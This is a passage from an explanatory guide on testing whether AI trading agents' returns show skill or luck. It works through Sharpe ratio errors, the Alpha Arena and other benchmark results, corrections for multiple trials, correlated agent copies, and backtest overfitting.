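Dividing 0.8 by the standard error gives a t-statistic of 2.48. An agent without skill would have a probability of about 0.007, or 1 in 150, of scoring that high. (This probability is one-sided, meaning it counts only unusually good results.) The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, or from about 10 to 86 points over 60 days. The record is therefore consistent with either a modest or an enormous advantage.

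The daily Sharpe ratio of the excess return is 0.8/2.5, or 0.32, which is 5.1 annualized. A daily ratio S measured over n days has a standard error of roughly √((1 + S²/2)/n), here 0.13 daily or 2.1 annualized. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the annualized ratio is about 1.0 to 9.2. The formula assumes normally distributed returns, so it understates the error for an account that makes many small gains and a few large losses.

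Both formulas also assume that daily results are independent. If successive days' results had a correlation of 0.2, the 60 days would provide as much information as 40 independent days, and the t-statistic would drop to 2.0.

### Why days count and trades don't

The sample size is 60 days, even though the agent made 20 trades a day, or 1,200 in all, because trades on the same day are often correlated. An agent that buys five technology stocks on the same morning, for example, will probably gain or lose on all of them together. If trades on the same day have a correlation of 0.5, 20 of them carry about as much information as two independent trades. An operator who treated all 1,200 as independent would raise the t-statistic from 2.48 to 8.0 without adding any evidence.

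Measuring the account more often doesn't help either. Splitting each day into 100 intervals divides the average return by 100 and the standard deviation by 10. With 6,000 observations instead of 60, the t-statistic is still 2.48.

A trade from Alpha Arena shows that many decisions can amount to very few bets. According to Nof1, Claude bought bitcoin worth about 6.5 times its account on 19 October 2025 and held it for almost 16 hours. The harness prompted Claude 443 times in that period, and Claude kept the position each time, so the 443 decisions amounted to one bet. Claude's total return rose from 2.6 to 23 per cent, mostly because of that bet. Two weeks later the account had lost about a third of its original stake.

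Even counting days can overstate the amount of evidence. An agent that buys one stock and holds it for 60 days has 60 daily returns but made only one choice, so a checker should also count the separate positions.

### How long a record must be

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting real skill. Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent power with a 5 per cent chance of passing an agent that has no skill. Calculating how long a record this requires takes three steps.

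1. If an agent's true annual Sharpe ratio is S, its t-statistic after T years will average S√T, with a standard deviation of about 1.
2. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level passes agents whose t-statistic is above 1.645.
3. For 80 per cent of skilled agents to pass, their average t-statistic must be 0.842 above that line, at 2.487. So T = (2.487/S)².

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Years needed | Trading days |
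|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 25 | 6,232 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 1,558 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 390 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 173 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 62 |

A 60-day test can therefore reliably detect only an annual ratio of about 5.1 or more. Even Goetzmann and colleagues' imaginary fund with perfect industry analysts reached only 4.26. An agent with a true ratio of 1, which many fund managers would be glad to have, would pass a 60-day test only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an agent with no skill. To pass, it would have to show a ratio of at least 3.4, so any such agent that passed would look more than three times as good as it was.

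The same reasoning applies to the invented agent's ratio of 5.1. Suppose the true ratios of comparable agents average zero with a standard deviation of 1, which seems generous given how little skill has shown up in the tests. Combined with the 60-day record, that assumption gives a best estimate of about 1.0 for this agent's true ratio. That amounts to 0.15 per cent a day, or 9 of the 48 points, and the rest most likely came from luck.

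An AI agent can rarely build a six-year record, because operators replace the models long before then. Alpha Arena's second round began less than three weeks after the first ended, and Grok 4.20 had already replaced Grok 4.

### Alpha Arena

#### The first season

Alpha Arena is probably the best-known live-money test of language models. Its first season ran for about 17 days, from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies through Hyperliquid, and received prices, volumes and technical indicators but no news. The rules capped leverage at 20 times, according to *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a retrospective on the Chinese news portal Sina.

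Published accounts differ on four of the six final balances. The table compares ForkLog's figures with those in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, which gives profits and losses that can be added to the $10,000 stake.

| Model | Protos | ForkLog |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
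| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

ForkLog attributes its balances to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. They may have been recorded at a different time from Protos' figures, or calculated with different values for open positions, but neither outlet explains the gap. Protos' figures are probably better, since they match the percentages that Sina published a year later. Anyone who has the accounts' addresses could check which figures are right in Hyperliquid's public records. The choice of figures changes the average loss only from 30 to 28 per cent, and the median from 44 to 38. In both versions, Qwen and DeepSeek made money and the other four lost heavily.

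Qwen's win is weak evidence of skill. Over 17 days, a test with 80 per cent power could detect only an annual Sharpe ratio of about 11.5 or higher. Qwen completed 43 trades, and Protos reports that 25 to 30 per cent of each model's trades made money, so about a dozen trades produced all of Qwen's gains. Qwen also paid $1,654 in fees, the most of any model, and these took about 43 per cent of the profit it would otherwise have made.

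Random trading could have matched the models' profits. Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, simulated accounts that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency. Around 27 October, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, about 10 per cent of the random accounts matched the best model's profit. That is the chance for a single account, and the chance that at least one of six would do as well by luck is higher. Most of the gains disappeared within days, and by the end Ross found no model doing better than random.

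#### The organiser's warnings

In its post on the season, Nof1 lists small samples, a short test period and bias from the prompt among the flaws, and warns against naming a permanent best model from a single run. In trials before the launch, the models' rankings and the correlations between them changed from run to run.

Nof1 also reports that the models were sensitive to the prompt. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in the opposite order despite a note explaining the order. Some models hesitated when the prompt used both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. Fees dominated the early results because the models traded too often for tiny gains, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to favour fewer and larger trades. A small change to the prompt might therefore have produced a different winner.

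Nof1 has more confidence in its findings about behaviour. Across its early runs, Claude rarely bet on falling prices, and Qwen took the largest positions and reported the most confidence, though this confidence had no apparent link to its results. Such habits can become clear within weeks because they appear in many separate decisions, whereas market movements hide a small advantage in profit for years. But Sina points out that the contest can't show whether these habits come from the model or from the risk rules in the prompt.

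#### The stock contests

Season 1.5, the round in which only 6 of 32 accounts made money, began on 20 November 2025. Its eight models traded tokens that track six American technology companies and the Nasdaq 100 index. Each model had a separate $10,000 account in each of four contests, for a total of $320,000. One contest was a baseline, another imposed strict limits on losses, a third showed each model its rivals' balances and rankings, and the last encouraged high leverage.

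Grok 4.20 had the best result, a gain of 34.59 per cent in the contest where models could see their rivals. Aigazine, an AI news site, reports that it also gained 3.66, 1.93 and 0.48 per cent in the other three. If so, one model accounted for four of the six profitable results. That would happen to a given model only about once in 800 times if each account had an independent 6 in 32 chance of a profit. But the four accounts shared a model and traded the same few stocks in the same fortnight, so a single correct view of those stocks could have lifted all of them. Three of the gains were also small enough for one bad day to erase. (Sina gives Grok's combined gain as 12.11 per cent, while these four figures average 10.2, so they probably don't all come from the same moment.)

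The models' behaviour also changed between rounds. Qwen made 43 trades in the first season. In the second, it made 1,418, while Grok won with 158 trades, ThinkAdvisor reports. The market, the prompt and the length of the contest were all different, so nobody can say which of them caused the change. Qwen's first-season record would have been a poor guide to how often it would trade in the second.

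#### Plans for a second season

Season 2 had not started by 27 November 2026, according to Sina. Nof1 raised $15 million in May and plans to focus on its own model, which could search the web and reason for longer. It also plans a longer contest, with buy-and-hold and simple momentum strategies for comparison. These changes would address some of the first season's flaws, though Nof1 would then be judging a contest it competes in. Azhang told Bloomberg in May that giving a language model money and leaving it to trade was "not a thing yet".

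### Identical agents with different results

Most live tests run each model once, so they can't separate a model's ability from luck. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 models pretend money for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models divided one portfolio among 15 American stocks and cash, and another among bets on Polymarket, a prediction market for future events. Trading was free in the simulation, which favours models that trade a lot.

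All 21 models made money on stocks, with gains between 1.78 and 6.25 per cent, which suggests that a rising market helped them all. Their annual Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.60 to 2.64. Over 50 days, the standard error of one such ratio is about 2.2, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models. The models held many of the same stocks, so the difference between two models' ratios has a smaller standard error. If their returns had a correlation of 0.9, for instance, it would be about 1.0. The gap of 2.04 would then be barely significant for two models chosen in advance, but not for the best and worst of 21.

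GPT-4.1 earned the most on stocks but lost 33.69 per cent on Polymarket, where only four models made a profit. The models' Sharpe ratios in the two markets were almost uncorrelated. Yu and colleagues conclude that success in one market does not carry over to another. That may be true, but the rankings would also be uncorrelated if they were mostly due to luck.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agents were guessing, by replacing each day's portfolio with the one the agent had held some days earlier. If the choices were random, old portfolios should do as well as new ones. On Polymarket the delay cost about 2 per cent, while on stocks a two-day delay slightly improved returns, by 0.03 per cent. They take this as evidence that the agents respond usefully to current information. The Polymarket result gives some support to this, but all 21 models faced the same 50 days and the same news,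 so they aren't 21 independent tests.

*AlphaForgeBench* measured the variation between runs directly. It had six models decide once a day throughout 2025 whether to put all their cash into bitcoin, sell all their bitcoin or do nothing. Each model went through the year five times with identical prompts and data, and with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The simulation had no trading costs. The table shows how often two runs of the same model chose the same action, and the approximate range of returns across the five runs.

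| Model | Same action (%) | Returns (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 88 | −20 to 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84 | −40 to 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | −30 to 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76 | −40 to −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36 to 48 | −50 to about 0 |

Another passage in the paper gives DeepSeek's top return as 40 per cent. The market was the same in every run, so all of this variation came from the models. Tiny rounding differences can change a model's answer even at temperature zero. A different purchase in January then leaves the agent with a different position in February, and the runs diverge. The highest and lowest of five random draws are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart, so Claude's 40-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 17 points between runs.

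Results from other systems vary more or less, depending on how they trade. Repeated runs in rta-bench-1 differed by 5.2 points. In the DX Research Group's real-money fleet, timing and luck explained some of the differences between vaults that shared a model and a harness.

Running more copies reduces this kind of luck but not the luck of the market. In the earlier example of copies without skill, each had a standard deviation of 19.4 points over 60 days. If their results are correlated at 0.5, the average of ten copies still has a standard deviation of 14.4 points, and the average of a thousand has 13.7. An operator who wants a more certain answer has to run the test for longer, or in several markets that move independently.

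*AlphaForgeBench* proposes avoiding the problem by having models write a trading program instead of trading. The program makes the same trades every time it runs on the same data. Across 903 tasks, returns varied far less between repeated attempts at one task than between tasks, and changing the temperature hardly affected the average Sharpe ratios. This method makes comparisons easy to repeat, but it tests a different ability from trading. It also relies on one stretch of price history, so a program can still do well because those years happened to suit it.

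### Checking every day

All the probabilities so far assume that the operator fixed the 60 days in advance. An operator who checks the record every evening and announces it as soon as it looks good has many chances to be lucky.

Suppose a checker treats a t-statistic above 1.96 or below −1.96 as significant. An account without skill has a 5 per cent chance of a significant result on a single check. The chance of at least one rises to about 19 per cent with ten evenly spaced checks. With daily checks for 60 days it is about a third, and in roughly half of those cases the account looks skilled rather than unusually bad. If the test has no end date, an account without skill is certain to produce a significant result eventually.

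The probability of 0.007 for the 84 per cent claim holds only if the operator decided before the test began to stop on day 60. If the operator stopped then because the results looked good, that figure doesn't apply, and nobody can calculate the right one without knowing the rule for stopping.

### A bound based on betting

Foster and colleagues' 20-fold test stays valid however often anyone checks, because in a fair game, a player who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* multiplying the stake by 20.

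In the proof, a player starts with $1 and plans to stop on reaching $20. Since the game is fair, the player's money can't average more than $1 at the end, whatever the stopping rule. If the player reaches $20 with probability p, that outcome alone contributes 20p dollars to the average. So 20p can't exceed 1, and p can't exceed 1/20. The same argument gives a limit of 1/c for any multiple c.

For a trading agent, the player's money corresponds to a dollar that compounds at the account's excess return. The earlier figure of 1.61 after 60 days assumed a steady gain of 0.8 per cent a day. With daily swings of 2.5 per cent, the dollar grows to about 1.58. The chance that an agent without skill would ever reach that level is at most 1/1.58, or 0.63. The record is therefore unremarkable by this measure, although it gave a probability of 0.007 under the usual assumptions.

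Most of the difference comes from the methods' assumptions. The t-test assumes that the end date was fixed in advance and that the recorded days are typical of the risks the agent took. The betting bound assumes neither, so it still holds if the agent risked losing the whole account but the loss didn't happen during the recorded period.

A checker willing to rule out such losses can get a tighter bound by making larger pretend bets. Suppose the checker decided before the first day to bet at six times the excess return, so that a gain of 0.8 per cent adds 4.8 per cent to the pretend dollar. Over the same 60 days the dollar would grow to about $9, which gives a bound of 0.11, and at that pace it would reach $20 after about 83 days. This works only if the account can never fall more than a sixth behind its benchmark in a single day, because a larger loss would put the pretend player in debt.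 An agent that sells insurance against rare events could easily break that condition, so the checker needs to see the agent's positions before using the higher multiple.

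## Correcting for the number of agents and strategies tried

The 1 in 150 probability for the 84 per cent claim applies to a single agent picked before the first day. This operator started 200 copies and picked one after the last day, so a checker needs to know how well the best of 200 agents without skill would do.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, illustrates the problem with the newsletter scam. A swindler sends a free stock market newsletter to a large number of people, telling half that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. Only those who got the correct prediction receive the next issue, which again tells half that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall. If the swindler starts with 6,400 people, 100 of them will see six correct predictions in a row, and some may pay for the seventh.

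### The best of 200 copies without skill

If one copy has a probability p of reaching some score by luck, the chance that at least one of N independent copies reaches it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For the claim's t-statistic of 2.48, p is 0.0066, so the chance is about 12 per cent with 20 copies and 73 per cent with 200.

It is also possible to estimate how high the best Sharpe ratio will be on average:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

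- N is the number of independent trials.
- V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across those trials.
- Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.995) is 2.58.
- γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718.

Over 60 days, the daily Sharpe ratio of an agent without skill varies around zero with a variance of about 1/60, so √V is 0.129. With 200 copies, the bracket is 2.77 and the expected best daily ratio is about 0.36, higher than the announced copy's 0.32. The luckiest of 200 copies without skill would beat its benchmark by about 54 percentage points on average, while the announced copy's return was 48 points after subtracting the market's contribution.

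### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, combine this expected best with the uncertainty of the record itself. Their measure corrects for picking the best of many trials and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4)]

SR is the reported ratio, T is the number of days, and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. The skewness, g₃, is negative when extreme losses outweigh extreme gains. The kurtosis, g₄, is 3 for normally distributed returns and higher when extreme days are more common. Both ratios must be daily, because an annual figure makes the result meaningless.

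For the invented account, SR is 0.32 and T is 60. With normal returns, the denominator is √(1 + 0.32²/2), or 1.025. With one trial there is nothing to choose from, so SR₀ is zero.

| Trials | Expected best by luck (SR₀) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

If a checker requires a value of at least 0.95, the equivalent of the usual 5 per cent test, three trials are enough to make the record fail. A value below 0.5 means the record is worse than the best result expected from luck alone.

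Occasional large losses lower the result further. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the figure for a single trial drops from 0.99 to 0.96. But the formula reflects only losses that have already happened.

The best Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone rises slowly as the number of trials grows. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) reports a study that had logged 545 trials when it evaluated its main strategies over 139 days. For that many trials, the best daily Sharpe ratio expected from luck was 0.26, far above that of any strategy in the study. The study later logged a total of 1,620 trials, which would raise the expected best only to about 0.29 over the same number of days.

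The chance that an agent is skilled depends partly on how common skilled agents are, which the deflated Sharpe ratio leaves out. A deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.39 therefore does not mean that the agent has a 39 per cent chance of being skilled. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists a similar confusion, between a p-value and the probability that an investment works, among five common errors. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) seems to make this kind of mistake in interpreting its result as a 40 per cent chance that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero.

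### Other corrections and when each fits

Investors commonly halve any backtested Sharpe ratio. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) calls this a serious mistake, because the right discount depends on the ratio and on the number of trials. In its example, a strategy has an annual ratio of 0.75 over 20 years. A single strategy without skill would get a result that extreme with a probability of 0.0008, but the best of 200 would do so with a probability of 0.15. A single strategy without skill would have the same 0.15 probability of a result as extreme as 0.32, so the paper cuts the ratio from 0.75 to 0.32, or by about 60 per cent. The same calculation for the 84 per cent claim, with 200 trials, cuts its annual ratio from 5.1 to about 0.2.

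#### Bonferroni, Holm and the false discovery rate

Harvey and Liu also compare three corrections on six strategies. The table shows each strategy's p-value and its threshold under each correction, with an overall error limit of 5 per cent.

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | False discovery rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0050 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0034 |
| 0.0090 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0068 |
| 0.0128 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0102 |
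| 0.0135 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0136 |
| 0.0450 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0170 |
| 0.0600 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0204 |
| **Strategies that pass** | **1** | **2** | **4** |

*Bonferroni's method* divides 5 per cent by the number of trials and applies that threshold to all of them.

*Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 5 per cent divided by six, the next with 5 per cent divided by five, then by four, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The third strategy narrowly fails, so the fourth fails too, even though its p-value is below the threshold in its row.

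The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of passing strategies that have no skill. This method passes the strategy in the lowest row whose p-value is below its threshold, along with every strategy above it. Here that is the fourth row, so the first three strategies also pass, even though their p-values are above their own thresholds. The thresholds in this version are strict enough to allow for any correlation between the strategies.

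The Bonferroni and Holm corrections both limit the chance of passing even one unskilled agent to 5 per cent, which suits a claim about a single announced winner. They set the same threshold for the best agent in a group, so Holm's method is more lenient only for the runners-up. With 200 copies, the winner would need a p-value of 0.00025 or less, which corresponds to a t-statistic of about 3.48. The invented account would have had to beat its benchmark by 67 points instead of 48.

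The false discovery rate suits a firm that wants to fund the 20 best agents out of 500 and can tolerate a few bad picks. Harvey and Liu think that ruling out every error is right for a space mission, where one failed part can be catastrophic, but that asset managers may accept more mistakes as they run more tests.

*High-Throughput Asset Pricing* (2023), which examines 136,000 trading strategies, calls the best approach "an unsettled question". Its main analysis uses shrinkage, which pulls each strategy's estimated return towards the typical return for its group. The earlier estimate of about 1.0 for the invented agent's true annual ratio also used shrinkage.

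#### The reality check

If a checker has every agent's daily returns, White's reality check is usually a better choice because it uses the actual correlations between those returns.

1. Make a table with a row for each day and a column for each agent, containing the agent's return minus the benchmark return.
2. Subtract each column's average from that column, so that no agent has an advantage left.
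3. Draw days at random, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original record. Each draw takes the whole row, so agents that lost money together still do so. Drawing short runs of consecutive days also preserves links from one day to the next.
4. Find the best agent's average in this artificial record.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial records in which the best average is at least as high as the real one.

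White applied the reality check to 3,654 simple models for predicting daily moves in the S&P 500 between June 1991 and May 1994. The best model predicted the direction correctly 54.7 per cent of the time, against 50.8 per cent for the benchmark. Its p-value was 0.0036 when tested as if it were the only model, but 0.204 under the reality check, which accounts for all the models tried.

The 3,654 models drew on the same 29 indicators, so many of their forecasts were alike. If the models had been independent, one of them would almost certainly have reached a p-value of 0.0036 by luck. The p-value of 0.204 matches what about 63 independent models would give.

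An operator can add trials to the test one at a time, keeping only the best result so far for the real record and for each artificial one. Several teams can therefore share a test without revealing their strategies, as long as they use the same random draws. But the test can't correct for trials that an operator leaves out.

Step 2 treats even a terrible agent as if it were as good as the benchmark, so adding bad, highly volatile agents makes it harder for a good one to pass. The economist Peter Hansen later refined the test by dividing each agent's lead by its standard error and reducing the influence of agents that are clearly worse than the benchmark. Hansen's version is safer for a fleet with many failures.

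### Why copies of one model are not independent trials

Copies of an agent share a model, a prompt and the day's news, so they often make the same trade without any contact. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap by giving 200 agents a paper-trading account of $100,000 each for seven American trading days, from 1 to 9 October 2026. The agents were built on four models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.6, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model had five groups of ten agents. One group worked in isolation, and the other four could read each other's messages or notes.

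The accounts gained 0.62 per cent in total, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 1.86 per cent. Of the 200 accounts, 136 made money but only 35 beat the fund. Some held a lot of cash in a rising market, but Fayaz and colleagues also compared each account with a version of the fund that held the same share of cash. Only 27 accounts beat that version, and the average account trailed it by 1.23 percentage points. These results don't include the $7,259 spent on inference for the agents.

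All 50 agents using Opus bought shares in the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the isolated agents, which had no way to communicate, bought at the same price in the same second. Someone who saw only the trades might have wrongly concluded that they were copying one another.

Other models varied more. Only two of Grok's ten isolated agents bought TSMC, and pairs of its isolated accounts had an average of 8 per cent of their money in the same holdings, excluding the index fund. The overlap was 20 to 44 per cent on Grok's three message boards. DeepSeek's overlap rose from 14 per cent in isolation to between 30 and 40 per cent when its agents could communicate, but Opus showed no consistent increase. Copies that share a message board or a common memory may therefore be less independent than isolated ones.

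If the 200 accounts had been independent, about 100 should have beaten the matched fund by chance, and the actual count of 27 would be overwhelming evidence that the agents did worse than chance. But many of them lost money on the same chip stocks, which cost the accounts $111,947 in total. Fayaz and colleagues warn that agents that communicate with each other are not independent repetitions of the experiment, and that seven days of results are weak evidence of lasting performance.

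The DX Research Group saw similar crowding with real money. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, 1,544 of its 3,454 active vaults bought the same memecoin within one hour on 1 March 2026, even though they had different owners and instructions. The vaults' portfolios also became more alike over the 21 days.

### The effective number of trials

The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would give the same result as the correlated ones, so it depends on which result the checker is calculating.

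Copies that behave alike provide fewer separate chances of a lucky winner. If every pair of the 200 copies has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one reaches a t-statistic of 2.48 by luck falls from 73 to about 24 per cent, the same as for about 41 independent copies. Using 41 trials instead of 200 raises the deflated Sharpe ratio from 0.39 to 0.61, which strengthens the operator's claim.

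When copies of an agent have correlated returns, an operator can't count each winning copy as a separate confirmation of skill. Among 200 independent copies without skill, about 10 would pass a 5 per cent test by luck, and 40 passing would be practically impossible. With a correlation of 0.5, 40 or more would pass about 7 per cent of the time, because one lucky bet can lift many copies together. For the average return of N copies with a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent copies is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is only about 2 for these 200.

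Real trials are rarely all equally correlated with one another, so *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* groups trials that behave alike into clusters. It combines each cluster into one strategy, then uses the number of clusters and the variance of the combined strategies' Sharpe ratios in the deflation formula.

Clustering also prevents an operator from lowering the expected best ratio by adding identical strategies. Suppose an operator has tried 20 independent strategies, which gives an expected best of 0.25. The operator then adds 180 identical strategies with a ratio of zero. N rises to 200, but the variance across trials falls by 90%, and the expected best drops to 0.11. Clustering would count the 180 additions as one trial and return the expected best to about 0.25.

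### When the operator does not disclose the number

Nobody would have known about the 200 copies without the bank statement. When the number of trials is unknown, a checker can estimate how many would make such a record likely by chance, and then ask whether the operator could have run that many.

If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one produces a t-statistic of 2.48 or higher passes 5 per cent at eight trials and 50 per cent at 105. The next table gives the number of trials needed for a 50 per cent chance at higher t-statistics.

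| t-statistic | Excess return over 60 days (points) | Independent trials |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.48 | 48 | 105 |
| 3 | 58 | 513 |
| 4 | 77 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | 97 | about 2.4 million |

An operator could easily run 105 trials by combining five prompts, seven models and three risk settings. Deposits of $100 each would tie up only $10,500. Inference would cost about $500 with the Qwen model or about $12,000 with Claude Fable 5, at the earlier rate of 240 calls per copy. Agents that do as much research as those in the swarm experiment would cost about $33,000.

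Trials can also accumulate without anyone intending to cheat. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, observes that an agent that proposes and refines its own strategies can run dozens of tests before its operator sees any results. Gencay's system automatically logs every strategy the agent evaluates and uses the count in the deflation formula. Without such a log, even an honest operator may not know how many strategies the agent tried.

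A longer record is much harder to explain by repeated trying. If the invented account had kept the same daily average and standard deviation for 252 days, its t-statistic would be about 5.1, and the operator would need more than three million independent trials for an even chance of matching it by luck. Getting lucky over many trials would no longer be a realistic explanation, but false figures or hidden risk could still explain the record.

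#### Other people's trials

An operator who ran only one agent may still be one of thousands who did the same. If each of Robinhood's roughly 150,000 agent-trading accounts ran one independent agent with no skill for 60 days, about 990 would reach a t-statistic of 2.48. The owners of those 990 accounts could truthfully say they had tried only once, and the public would mostly hear from them rather than from the other 149,000.

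The number of trials to correct for therefore depends on how the checker came across the claim. If the checker chose the operator before seeing any results, only that operator's trials matter. If the checker heard about the agent because it had done well, all the agents the checker might have heard about in the same way matter too, though nobody can count them exactly. Harvey and Liu face the same problem with academic research, where at least 316 factors had been tested as explanations of share returns and thousands more may have gone unreported.

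### The reply that the hypothesis came first

An operator might answer that this correction doesn't apply because they fixed the agent, the account and the dates in advance. If that's true, it's a good reply. Harvey and Liu accept an uncorrected p-value when researchers start from an economic theory and test it directly, and Gencay argues that a hypothesis registered in advance needs almost no deflation. In that case, the invented account's deflated Sharpe ratio would be 0.99.

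The operator may even have tried hundreds of prompts before the 60 live days began. If those trials used only earlier data, the operator could not have chosen a prompt because it got lucky during the live period. The live result therefore needs no correction for the number of prompts tried, though any backtest used to choose among them does.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* applies a stricter correction, deflating the results of its pre-registered strategies for all 545 trials in its ledger. This guards against earlier trials having influenced the choice of strategies through overlapping data, but it overcorrects if the test days were entirely new and the researchers committed to a single strategy.

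Registering an agent in advance does not remove the need for correction if the operator registered 200 copies, because the best one may still have been lucky. The operator also needs dated proof of the registration, since anyone can describe a winning strategy as the original plan. Even if the operator ran only one trial, a 60-day record leaves wide uncertainty about the agent's skill.

### The verdict on the 84 per cent claim

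The account's figures are true, but they provide almost no evidence that the agent is a capable trader. Market exposure explains 36 of the 84 points. If 200 unskilled copies traded independently, the best would match or exceed the remaining 48 points about 73 per cent of the time. If the copies' returns had a correlation of 0.5, the best would still do so about 24 per cent of the time.

A correlation of 0.9 would reduce that chance to about 5 per cent. But the copies would then have performed so similarly that the other 199 should also have beaten the benchmark, by about 30 points on average, and the operator would have had a strong reason to publish their results.

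The agent could still have some skill, and the missing accounts are the best available evidence of whether it does. If their average return is close to the benchmark's, a customer should expect a new copy of the agent to earn roughly the benchmark return, before the agent's fees. If the operator won't release those accounts, a checker should ignore the 84 per cent and judge the agent on a new record from one account named in advance.

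## Treating backtests offered as track records

The operator of the 84 per cent agent might answer that verdict with a backtest in which the same agent, run on market data from 2021 to 2025, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3. Over five years that gives a t-statistic of 3 × √5, or about 6.7, which luck can't plausibly explain. Among a million independent strategies without skill, the best would be expected to show a ratio of only about 2.2 over the same period. Taken at face value, the backtest is much stronger evidence than the 60 live days.

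A backtest is much quicker than a live test and can include crashes that happened before the agent existed. But the operator already knows how those years turned out, and the model's training data may cover them too. The result can look good because the operator fitted the strategy to the period, later information leaked into the simulation, or the model memorized what happened. Adding more years makes luck a less likely explanation but doesn't address leakage or memorization.

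### Fitting to the past

Overfitting means choosing settings that suit accidents of the test period, which won't happen again. An operator who tries 50 prompts on the same five years and keeps the best one will overfit to some degree, even without meaning to. Researchers do it too. Xu and colleagues point out that the developers of FinMem, a trading agent with a layered memory, chose the risk setting that earned the highest cumulative return during the test itself. The developers also repeated the test five times and reported a significance test, but neither corrects for how they chose the setting.

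#### The probability of backtest overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to estimate how badly a strategy search has overfitted. The method needs the returns of every strategy the operator tried, including the rejected ones.

1. Divide the test period into an even number of equal blocks.
2. Pick the strategy that did best on half of the blocks.
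3. Rank that winner against the other strategies on the remaining blocks.
4. Repeat this for every way of choosing half of the blocks.
5. Count how often the winner came out in the lower half of the ranking. That share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

Suppose an operator tests four prompts over one year and treats each quarter as a block. These invented returns are in per cent and are summed without compounding.

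| Prompt | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 14 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| C | −3 | 5 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Prompt A has the best year, so the operator would announce it. There are six ways to choose two quarters out of four.

| Quarters used to choose | Winner | Winner's rank in the other two |
|---|---|---:|
| Q1, Q2 | A | 4th |
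| Q1, Q3 | A | 3rd |
| Q1, Q4 | A | 4th |
| Q2, Q3 | C | 4th |
| Q2, Q4 | B | 2nd |
| Q3, Q4 | B | 2nd |

The winner ranks in the lower half in four of the six splits, so the probability of overfitting is 67 per cent. Prompt A wins only when the quarters used to pick the winner include its one good quarter, and it does badly in the rest of the year. If none of the prompts had any skill, the figure would average about 50 per cent. In practice, researchers rank by Sharpe ratio and use more blocks. Gencay uses 16, which gives 12,870 splits.

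The method compares strategies only with one another, so if nearly all of them lose money, the winner can keep its high rank and still be worthless.

#### How 888 backtests held up

Quantopian was an online platform where members of the public wrote and backtested trading programs. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these programs with at least six months of each program's results on later data. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance. The more often an author had backtested a program, the further its later results fell short of the backtest, which is what overfitting would produce.

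That link is bound to be somewhat weak, because six months of returns are mostly noise. If nobody had overfitted and the strategies' true annual ratios had a standard deviation of 1, a five-year backtest would explain about 28 per cent of the variation in a six-month result. The observed figure is less than a tenth of that, so either the backtests were badly overfitted or the strategies hardly differed in skill. Either way, an investor would have gained very little by picking the program with the best backtest.

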